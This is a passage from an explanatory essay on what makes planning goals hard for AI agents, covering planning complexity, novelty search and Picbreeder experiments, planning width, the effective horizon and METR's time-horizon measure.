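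Some plans almost certainly have no short description that allows such a lookup. The paper constructs a problem whose only plan works through every logic puzzle of a given size. At a known step for each puzzle, the plan contains one action if the puzzle has a solution and a different one if it doesn't. A short description with quick lookup would therefore let us quickly tell whether any puzzle of that size has a solution. If such descriptions existed for every size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

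Yet the agent can carry out this plan without thinking, because only one action is available at each step. Its policy is extremely simple, but there is probably no faster way to find out what it will do at step one trillion than to go through all the steps before it.

Getting the next action quickly also doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches its goal quickly. The paper shows that when the agent can undo every move, there is always a short program that supplies the next action promptly. The program has the agent repeatedly take a step and undo it while an ordinary planner works out the next useful step in the background. The paper calls this "to some extent a nonsense algorithm", since the agent may repeat this for an exponentially long time between useful steps.

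A short, quick policy doesn't always exist either. Liberatore, in *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*, considers four short forms of a plan: small circuits that give the action or the state, based on either the step number or the previous state. The circuit that gives an action for each state is a policy. Liberatore constructs problems where the agent must declare whether a logic puzzle has a solution, then go through all the possible settings of the variables, and can continue to the next puzzle only if it was right. A policy has to know each answer at the outset. Unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false, none of the four forms can represent such a plan in a reasonable amount of space. (Liberatore allows somewhat more powerful actions than STRIPS does.)

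Good advice about the environment doesn't make planning easy in general. Suppose an all-knowing adviser studies the facts and actions, but not the start or the goal, and writes a guide of polynomial length. *Algorithms and Limits* proves that no such guide could let a planner quickly tell, for every start and goal, whether a plan exists, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. An adviser who also knew the start and goal could still give useful hints. In the logic-puzzle family above, for example, one bit would reveal the first action.

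Liberatore also gives a use for plans that are too long to carry out. To check whether a machine can ever reach a dangerous state, engineers can treat that state as a goal. A plan that reaches it proves that the machine is unsafe, even if the plan has a trillion steps.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

"PSPACE-complete" describes how hard a family of problems can get, and a particular task may be far easier. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, note that most standard test problems for planners are NP-complete or easier, and that many planners handle them well. They add that many applications never need exponentially long plans. A household robot may deal with hundreds of facts, but it can usually reach the lamp in a few dozen steps.

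PSPACE-complete planning problems can also differ greatly in difficulty. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action is powerful enough to solve a PSPACE-complete problem. They separate the difficulty of long plans from the difficulty of powerful actions by writing a limit on the number of steps into the problem as tally marks, so a limit of a million steps takes a million marks. The problem description then grows with the limit, so even exponentially long plans are not long compared with it. Measured this way, ordinary STRIPS planning is only NP-complete, while planning with more powerful actions can still be harder.

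Even knowing whether a planning problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete may not help much in predicting how long it takes to solve. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson describe two families of STRIPS problems, one NP-complete and one PSPACE-complete, that take roughly the same time to solve. They also show that for many kinds of STRIPS problem with n facts, a planner needs little more than 2^n steps, and that no planner can do much better in the worst case if a strong version of a standard conjecture holds. The worst case would then take about as long as visiting every state once. That is about a trillion steps for 40 facts, which a computer can manage, but about 10^30 for 100 facts, which is far too many.

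All these results describe how the difficulty of planning grows as problems get larger, so they don't show how hard any single problem is. Erol and colleagues even show that planning takes constant time when the whole list of facts and actions is fixed in advance. There are then only finitely many combinations of start and goal, so a table could hold all the answers. But for 40 facts, the table would need about 10^31 entries.

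An easy problem can have both a long goal and a vast number of states. In the blocks world, a standard test for planners, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. With 1,000 blocks, the goal has to specify where each block ends up, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous. But as Bylander points out, the robot can unstack all the blocks and then build the required stacks from the table up. That takes at most two moves per block, or 2,000 moves. Finding the smallest number of moves is NP-hard, so adding "in as few moves as possible" to the goal makes it much harder to achieve.

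## Does aiming at a stated goal help an agent reach it?

The robot that unstacks all its blocks before rebuilding has a method that works for every arrangement. An agent without such a method often relies on a score for how close it is to the goal, and makes whatever changes raise the score. This can fail even with four blocks. Suppose A is on B and B is on C, with D beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B, B on C and C on D, and the score is the number of these conditions met. Two already hold, but the agent has to take A off B and B off C before it can move C onto D, so the score must fall to zero before it can reach three. No first move raises the score, so an agent that accepts only improvements makes no moves.

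### Deception and stepping stones

A measure of closeness is deceptive if following it leads the search away from the goal or into a dead end. The term comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and copies the best ones with random changes. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them further in. Intermediate states like this one, called stepping stones, often don't resemble the goal, so a score based on resemblance doesn't reward them.

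Deception is a fault in the measure, and the same goal can have better and worse measures. When the agent knows the result of every action, the number of steps still needed is never a deceptive measure. In the blocks example, it starts at five, and each correct move lowers it by one. But calculating that number generally requires solving the planning problem, so designers use something easier to calculate, such as how many blocks are in place.

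Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. So goal-directed evolution fails on deceptive problems by definition. Experiments are needed to show how common such problems are and whether another method does better on them.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It uses the goal only to check whether to stop.

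The designer first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. Each candidate x then receives the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to that of x, taken from the current population and an archive of past behaviours. The score is called sparseness, because it is high where few candidates have been. If it exceeds a threshold, the behaviour joins the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes, and the cycle repeats.

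For example, if k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 2, even if it is right beside the goal. A robot that finishes 20, 22 and 24 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 22, even if it went the wrong way.

Novelty search is more selective than trying everything, because many different candidates behave alike and a new behaviour often requires a new ability. For example, a two-legged robot rewarded for distance may learn to fall forwards as far as possible. Novelty search stops rewarding falls once the robot has fallen in every easy way, and staying upright then earns points because it is new.

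### Robots in mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to get through a maze. Each robot had a small neural network, sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass pointing to the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. The researchers changed only the score, which was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal in one version, the novelty of its final position in another, and random in a third. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

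| Maze | Distance to goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, while the real route passes through places that score much worse. Choosing parents by their distance to the goal worked no better there than choosing them at random.

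All three mazes have the same goal description, to finish within five units of a given spot, and the same formula for the distance score. Only the walls differ, but goal-directed search is certain to succeed in one maze and almost certain to fail in another.

The walls are also why novelty search works. In a closed maze, a robot can finish somewhere new only by getting past obstacles that stopped earlier robots. With two outer walls gone, it can keep finishing in new places by wandering into the empty space outside in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs isn't statistically significant, so neither method had a clear advantage there.

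Novelty search leaves out the goal, but it still depends on some knowledge of the task, which the designer puts into the description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by final position because the goal is a position. Recording 200 points along each robot's path worked about as well, and so did most coarser descriptions. But when they described behaviour only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description treats all places at the same distance from the goal as the same, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze.

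In a second experiment, two-legged walkers had 15 seconds to travel as far as possible. Over 50 runs, walkers evolved with novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, while those evolved for distance averaged 2.88. The best walker from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one evolved for distance travelled 6.8. Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with about 88 connections on average compared with 273. For solutions to the medium maze, the figures were 25 and 67. Aiming directly at the goal tended to produce larger networks as well as worse results.

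Later maze tests gave similar results. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) compared novelty search and search by distance with surprise search, which predicts where the next robots will finish and rewards those that finish elsewhere. In four hand-made mazes and 60 random ones, novelty search and surprise search both beat search by distance.

### Six images from Picbreeder

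Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set with random changes. Users could publish their results for others to continue from. Each image came from a small neural network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned a brightness. The network is a compact description of the image. For example, the network for an image called the Eye has 10 functions and 16 connections, while the image itself has 16,384 pixels at the size used in the experiment below.

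People found butterflies, cars and a skull on Picbreeder, but rarely by trying to. The skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users who set out to make a particular thing, such as a flower, usually failed.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images from such networks and made them targets for the same algorithm (*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*). They replaced the human user with a score for resemblance, based on the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations per run.

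| Image | Functions | Connections | Generations to the original | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 10 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 25 | 75 | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 23 | 57 | 74 | 0 |

Across all six images, the algorithm tended to succeed less often when the networks were larger. It reached the Eye once and never reached the Warp, which has a shorter network description, but chance could easily explain a difference of one run. The difference between the Warp and the Crescent is less likely to be due to chance. The Warp originally took 5 generations and the Crescent took 12, yet the algorithm re-evolved the Crescent in 11 runs and the Warp in none.

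Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. The re-evolved Crescents averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections, compared with 7 of each in the original. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the score rewards small local improvements, so the algorithm assembles the picture piece by piece and never finds the overall structure.

### Do ambitious goals block their own achievement?

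Lehman and Stanley (2011) conclude from results like these, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". The further away a goal is, the more stepping stones lie on the way and the less they resemble the goal, so closeness to the goal becomes a less useful guide. Their main example is natural evolution, which produced humans from flatworm-like ancestors without aiming at humans. They add that mathematics, art and technology have no single final goal either. They also argue that a fixed goal must eventually stop innovation, because the search either gets stuck, if the goal is deceptive, or ends when it reaches the goal.

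The Picbreeder experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that aiming at a goal makes it harder to reach. The Skull took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images, while each failed run tried up to 4.5 million, but the smaller figure covers only the Skull's own lineage and leaves out all the other images that people bred on the site. Woolley and Stanley also chose their targets after somebody had found them. Suppose a card player deals a bridge hand, writes it down and tries to deal the same hand again. That could take hundreds of billions of attempts, but wanting the hand didn't make it harder to get. To show that having a target caused the failures, we would need to know how often people without a target produce the Skull. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving it again from scratch is "virtually impossible", even for a human.

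They suggest judging an algorithm by the variety of things it discovers rather than by whether it can repeat a discovery. That makes sense for a website full of pictures, but not for an agent whose owner wants a specific result, such as a lamp turned on. The maze experiments don't have this problem because the researchers set the goal before running any of the methods.

Another objection is that the measure of resemblance was crude. Woolley and Stanley tested the measure on the Simple image by giving the algorithm the correct network layout and leaving it only five connection weights to tune. The algorithm succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a better measure would make things worse, because the Eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye and would score even lower.

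This reply holds for their algorithm but not for every algorithm. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the Skull almost perfectly with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every connection to reduce the error, so it also rewards resemblance to the target. But this worked only when they started with a layered version of the original Skull network's layout, so it needed part of the earlier discovery. The copy was also harder to build on. Changing one connection in the original network can open the mouth or close an eye, but such changes in the copy just distort the face.

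A search without a stated goal can still be heavily guided. Picbreeder's users were people, who know what eyes and butterflies look like. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replacing the users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, and giving it no target. The paper measured how closely the resulting images matched 1,824 common objects. Random choices scored 0.080, the model 0.087 and the original users 0.089, so the selectors do contribute something. People also contributed more visual variety, scoring 0.681 against 0.614 for the model and 0.612 for random choices.

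Dropping the goal doesn't remove the difficulty either. Lehman and Stanley tested 360 random mazes whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 squares. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than search by distance, but every method did worse as the routes grew longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes above 80 squares. They call novelty search "no panacea" and suggest that, beyond some level of complexity, seeking any specific goal from a random start may be futile.

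Agents reach many goals people set for them, including famous ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified in November 2026, is a mixed case. Alpöge was trying to prove the hypothesis, but recognised a version of the successful method in an argument that OpenAI had released in October and that its model had produced while working on a different problem. A community can therefore collect stepping stones to one goal while its members pursue others. This fits Lehman and Stanley's description of mathematics, but it gives no individual a reason to stop having goals.

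### Aiming at one hard goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that aiming at one distant goal can be more effective than working up to it. They gave agents four tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block to a bin, inserting a peg into a hole and getting through a spiral maze. Random actions failed in all 600,000 attempts at each of the three robot-arm tasks and all 400,000 attempts at the maze.

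The agent received no rewards and saw only an example of the final state, which it tried to reach in every attempt. Its first success came after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Long before that, it had learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. It succeeded more often than a version that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

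The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses the agent's own past attempts to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a given later state. The agent then prefers actions that seem likely to lead to the goal. During training, it also learns to reach other states it has visited, and it did worse when trained only on the single goal.

This suggests a way to reconcile the results with the mazes. A spot just behind a wall is close in a straight line, but an agent can learn from experience that being near the wall rarely leads there. Its measure of closeness depends on how the environment works, so it may be less deceptive. However, Liu and colleagues don't claim to know why the method works, and the agent has no direct evidence about how to reach the goal before its first success. When they changed the mathematical form of the estimates, the advantage disappeared.

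The researchers also tested an older algorithm with detailed, hand-written rewards for progress. The rewards it earned rose throughout training, but it rarely reached the goal. When they gave their own agent an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Aiming at a goal can therefore produce useful exploration but doesn't guarantee it.

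### Keeping both a goal and an archive

An agent can pursue both a goal and variety. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides behaviours into cells, such as regions of a maze, and keeps the best candidate found in each cell. It can keep a robot that finishes far from the goal because it compares that robot only with others that finish in the same region. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* proposes that such methods protect stepping stones that a search for the highest score would discard. According to Earle and colleagues, evolution towards a single target also fails in later work on Picbreeder images, but adding this kind of variety helps.

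Splitting a goal into parts can also help an agent reach it. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) replaced one total score with many partial scores, such as the progress a robot makes in each part of a maze. To choose a parent, their algorithm puts the partial scores in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. A candidate that does very well in one area can therefore be chosen even if its total score is low.

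They also tried the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A route that covers 63 squares scores almost perfectly but may have little in common with any complete tour. With 16 or 64 partial scores, their method found longer routes than MAP-Elites. It also found the best solution to a deceptive maze faster, without measuring variety. In these cases, the trouble came from reducing all progress to one number, not from having a goal.

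Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for playing video games in which points are rare. The agent keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. If it finds a better route to an archived situation, with more points or fewer steps, it saves that route. The agent still aims for a high score, but it doesn't lose a promising position just because it has earned no points yet.

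More recent systems use language models to make the changes. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a model rewrites programs, an automatic test scores them, and an archive keeps a varied set of good ones to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 needs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. Its best agent's score on a set of software tasks rose from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, did worse. Both systems have a stated objective with an automatic test, so their success supports keeping a variety of solutions while pursuing a goal rather than abandoning the goal.

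### Open-endedness

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things, as natural evolution seems to. Edward Hughes and colleagues made this more precise in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define it relative to an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

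- Its products are novel. For any fixed t, the error keeps reaching new heights as T increases, so what the observer has seen so far becomes a worse and worse guide.
- Its products are learnable. For any fixed T, the error falls as t increases, so seeing more of the history helps.

An endless string of ones isn't open-ended, because an observer who has seen a few can predict the rest. An endless string of random digits has high Kolmogorov complexity, but it isn't open-ended either, because watching it for longer never improves the observer's predictions.

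Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by novelty and learnability, without mentioning a goal. They note that these two properties don't guarantee coverage, so an open-ended system could keep producing useful stepping stones forever and never reach a particular target.

Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on who judges it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using people or language models as judges, and leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree. Earle and colleagues later found a case where observers would probably disagree. When the Picbreeder model was given 1,000 different personalities, its images scored 0.734 for variety of meaning, slightly above the human collection's 0.730. A language model wrote the captions used to calculate that score. But 10–20% of the images in the runs with many personalities were dense patterns that people can't interpret.

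In other runs, the model could see its ten previous steps and produced huge numbers of nearly identical images of drink cans. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), shows the highest-rated images from one of these runs. All of them show a can lid from above, and the model rated each one five out of five.

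## What predicts difficulty better than the length of the description?

Novelty search uses its goal only to check whether to stop. A similar idea in automated planning led to a well-tested measure of difficulty. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner describe a planner that tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on, and discards every state that contains nothing new.

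A setting k determines what counts as new. If k is 1, the planner keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. If k is 2, it also keeps a state in which two facts are true together for the first time. With N facts, the planner explores at most about N^k states. For 40 facts, that is 40 states when k is 1 and 1,600 when k is 2, out of 1.1 trillion possible states.

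### Planning width

The width of a problem is the smallest k for which a certain kind of chain exists. Each link in the chain is a set of at most k facts, and the chain has to meet three conditions:

- The facts in the first link are true at the start.
- Any shortest plan for one link becomes a shortest plan for the next if the agent adds one suitable action.
- Any shortest plan for the last link is also a shortest plan for the goal.

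If a problem has width k, the planner is certain to find a shortest plan with that setting.

Suppose a robot arm has to put a buried block on the table. The links are "the top block is clear", "the arm holds the top block", "the top block is on the table", "the arm holds the second block" and so on. Each link is a single fact, so the width is 1. Putting block x on block y has width 2 when both are buried in different stacks. x has to stay clear while the arm removes the blocks above y, so the links must pair "x is clear" with facts about y's stack.

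Lipovetzky and Geffner took the test problems from past planning competitions, which cover 37 domains, and split every goal into single facts. This gave 37,921 goals. They ran the planner on each one, raising k until it succeeded.

| Smallest k that worked | Average across domains | Share of all goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | about 76% |
| 2 | 51.3% | about 18% |
| More than 2 | 11.7% | about 5% |

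The two columns differ because one domain supplies 21,859 of the goals, and k = 1 was enough for all of those. The successful k can be lower than the true width because the planner sometimes finds a longer plan early.

With a limit of two hours and two gigabytes of memory per goal, the planner solved 34,627 of the goals. Ordinary breadth-first search, which discards only exact repeats, solved 8,762. A planner guided by estimates of the distance to the goal solved 34,849, so ignoring the goal made little difference.

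Most of the original problems have goals with several facts. Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner achieves these facts one at a time, keeping the earlier ones true as it goes. It doesn't count a fact as achieved if the agent will have to undo it later. In the example with four blocks, A is on B and B is on C, and C has to go onto D. Two of the three goal conditions already hold, but the planner counts neither because the agent must undo both to move C. The first condition it counts is C on D. This approach solved 27 of 30 problems about lifts and 21 of 22 about depots, compared with 16 and 11 for the planner guided by distance estimates. However, the same approach solved only 1 of 20 problems about a robot barman.

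Lipovetzky and Geffner conclude that if a domain has low width for single-fact goals, only goals with several facts can make its problems hard. This holds only for the domains as their designers wrote them, so it doesn't show that longer goals are harder in general. Adding a "finish" action turns a goal of 25 facts into the single fact "done". This rewording makes no real difference to the agent, and the width stays the same (unless the old goal took at most one step), because "finish" must be the last action in any shortest plan, so removing the last link from a chain for "done" leaves a chain for the old goal.

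The 40-lamp counter also has a single-fact goal, but its width is at least 10. Each link takes one more action to reach than the link before, so a plan of 550 billion steps needs more than 550 billion different links. Only about 162 billion different links can be made from nine or fewer facts, even if "lamp 7 is off" counts as a fact.

Width depends on how the designer describes the environment. Bonet and Geffner (2020), in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width*, give the example of emptying a box of marbles one at a time. If the description includes only which marbles are in the box, the width grows with the number of marbles. If it also includes the number of marbles left, the width is 1. The count adds no information, but with it, every removal produces a new fact, such as "six marbles left", so the planner keeps the states that make progress.

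A later paper, *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023), explains why so many domains have low width. It shows that a family of problems has bounded width if one general policy solves them all by shortest plans and an agent can follow that policy while keeping track of only a few facts at a time. "Take the top block off and put it on the table" is such a policy for uncovering a block, however tall the stack.

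Width is less useful for forecasting the difficulty of one unfamiliar problem, because researchers usually measure it by running the planner until it succeeds, which solves the problem. It is more useful for a family of problems, where a proof or a few small cases can indicate how hard the large ones will be.

### How many simple policies work?

Hernández-Orallo proposes that a task is easy if many simple policies do well at it. The measure assumes an agent that draws policies at random, where each extra bit of length halves a policy's chance of being drawn. The task's difficulty is log₂ of the number of policies the agent has to try for an even chance of finding one that scores well enough.

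If the shortest of the best policies has K bits, the agent needs at most about 2^K tries to find it, as in Levin's universal search. It needs fewer if several policies work, or if a shorter policy does almost as well and that is good enough for the task. This makes the number of tries a steadier measure of difficulty than the length of the best policy. In one of Hernández-Orallo's environments, that length came out as 3, 7 or 15, depending on the sample and how the policies were tested.

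These environments were cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and change according to a fixed rule. Hernández-Orallo used a ring of 21 cells. At each step, the agent could move to a neighbouring cell and change the value of the cell it was on. It scored points for nearby 1s, and closer 1s counted for more. The scoring, the agent's abilities and the starting pattern were the same in every environment, and only the rule differed. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes at most 8 bits.

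Each policy was a short program that ran for 300 steps. The table shows roughly how many policies the agent had to draw for a 50% chance of success, in a small sample of 1,900 policies and a larger one of 9,500. "Near-best" means scoring at least three quarters of the way from the sample's average score to its best score.

| Rule | Best score, small sample | Near-best, small sample | Best score, larger sample | Near-best, larger sample |
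|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 29 | 12 | 43 | 13 |
| 122 | 260 | 170 | 420 | 190 |
| 164 | 450 | 320 | 1,500 | 670 |
| 110 | 480 | 9 | 5,500 | 470 |

In the larger sample, finding the best policy took over 100 times as many draws under rule 110 as under rule 184, although the goal was identical. The complexity of the patterns that the rules produce didn't predict difficulty either. Earlier studies had ranked the four rules by how well a computer could compress their patterns, and rule 164 was the simplest, but it was the second hardest for the agent. These four environments provide a counterexample, but they are too few to show that pattern complexity and difficulty are generally uncorrelated.

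When the best possible score is unknown, this measure may also make a task seem easy only because nobody has found a better policy yet. Rule 110 shows the problem. In the small sample, near-best policies were easier to find under rule 110 than under any other rule, but in the larger sample they were harder to find than under two of the others. The larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the best score from 0.74 to 0.81 and the near-best threshold from about 0.70 to 0.75.

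These figures come from sampling fixed policies. Hernández-Orallo points out that when a real agent finds a promising policy, it usually modifies that policy instead of drawing a new one at random. How well modification works depends on the agent's method, and a deceptive score can make it work worse than random drawing.

### Looking ahead with random play

The effective horizon estimates how far ahead an agent has to search if it judges the more distant future by acting at random. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan introduced it in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). Their calculation imagines an agent that considers every possible sequence of its next k actions. It tries each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the run ends, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average score. If there are A actions to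 choose from, the effective horizon is

H = the smallest value of k + log_A m,

over all settings of k and m that give the agent at least an even chance of finding the best policy. There are A^k sequences to try m times each, so every decision takes A^H trials.

For the safe with a six-digit combination, A is 10. Suppose the burglar scores a point only when the safe opens. Even with the first digit correct, random guesses at the other five open the safe only about once in 100,000 tries, so with k = 1, m must be about 100,000. The effective horizon is then about 1 + 5 = 6, and choosing the first digit takes about a million trials. Now suppose the instruction is still "open the safe", but the lock clicks at every correct digit and each click scores a point. About ten trials of each digit are usually enough, so the effective horizon falls to about 2.

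Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic environments from standard tests of reinforcement learning, including Atari games. In a deterministic environment, an action always has the same result in the same state. The effective horizon matched the performance of two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, more closely than earlier theoretical measures did. The algorithms tended to succeed when the action that looked best under random play was also the best action overall, and to fail otherwise.

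This calculation uses random play, which makes sense for an agent that starts with no knowledge. A language model asked to open a safe might look for the manual first, and we can learn little about how hard that is by trying random digits.

### Goals with several parts

We can also measure a goal by the number of steps it specifies. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal's depth as the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. "Fetch the key, then unlock the door, then switch on the lamp" has depth three. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the deepest one.

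They prove that an agent can handle every goal up to a large depth only if its policy contains an accurate model of the environment. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then a researcher can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

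√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, if a faulty switch works only some of the time, the agent might choose between "the switch works at least 70 times in 100 presses" and "it works fewer than 70 times". By varying the number 70 and seeing when the agent's choice changes, we can estimate how reliable the switch is. Deeper goals, which involve more presses, allow a finer estimate.

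Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

For goals that concern only the next state, even a perfect agent's policy needn't contain any information about these probabilities. So depth helps show what an agent must learn to be competent at a whole range of goals, but it is a poor guide to the difficulty of one particular goal, which Richens and colleagues didn't design it to measure. Typing the dictated number is easy, for example, though it has a depth of 10,000 if each digit is a subgoal. "Eventually, the top lamp is on" has a depth of one but takes half a trillion steps with the 40-lamp counter.

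### Rating the complexity of goals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI agents by the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Their examples all take only a few words to describe, but turning off a light switch is easier than finding a suitable life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a national economy.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | It has no goal, so it isn't an agent |
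| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | Break a goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
| GC.4 | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones |

They suggest several ways to make this more exact, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the unpredictability of the goal states, or the computation needed to achieve the goal. But these measures can give opposite answers. The dictated number has far higher Kolmogorov complexity than the goal of finding a text whose hash begins with 90 zero bits, but takes much less computation to achieve.

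They also link the levels to complexity classes, typically P for GC.1 and often NP for GC.3. This link is hard to apply to a single goal, because the classes describe families of problems, and NP includes even the easy families in P.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, calls goal complexity intuitive but "difficult to articulate". It reproduces the scale and matches the top level to types of problems such as undecidable ones. No computer program can solve every case of an undecidable problem, so doing so can't be a literal requirement for an AI agent to reach that level.

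Lassiter and Bent object more sharply to another scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which rates how general an agent is by the range of tasks it has mastered but, they say, never defines mastery. They suggest borrowing a definition from behavioural research, based on a level of accuracy and how often the learner reaches it. The goal-complexity scale could use a similar definition, since "fairly direct" is also open to interpretation. Two evaluators could watch the same robot cross a flat and disagree about whether it reached GC.1 or GC.2.

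### How long people take

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a more practical measure, which is how long people need for comparable tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this to calculate a model's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated how long skilled people take to do 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

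chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person takes and b determines how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of a little under an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. Measuring a stronger model requires longer tasks, which take skilled people longer and cost more.

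How long a person takes also depends on what that person already knows. On a few of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A computer can score most of the tasks. They are also tidier than much real work, and the models did worse on the messier tasks. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything that takes people ten hours.

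Human time also combines different sources of difficulty. Typing the dictated number takes a person almost three hours, and finding a subtle bug that takes one keystroke to fix might take as long. A speech-to-text program could easily transcribe the number but couldn't look for the bug at all. Human time predicts difficulty well for METR's tasks partly because METR chose tasks that need some skill.

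*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) separates an environment's own complexity from the complexity that depends on the agent and its skills. One example is an underwater vehicle whose planner worked in simulation, where every change in the sensor readings meant that something had really changed. At sea, the readings were noisy, and such a planner can get stuck replanning over and over. Its developers had to simplify the sensor data before the vehicle could do almost any task. A person steering the vehicle might hardly have noticed the noise, so measuring how long a person takes wouldn't have revealed this problem.

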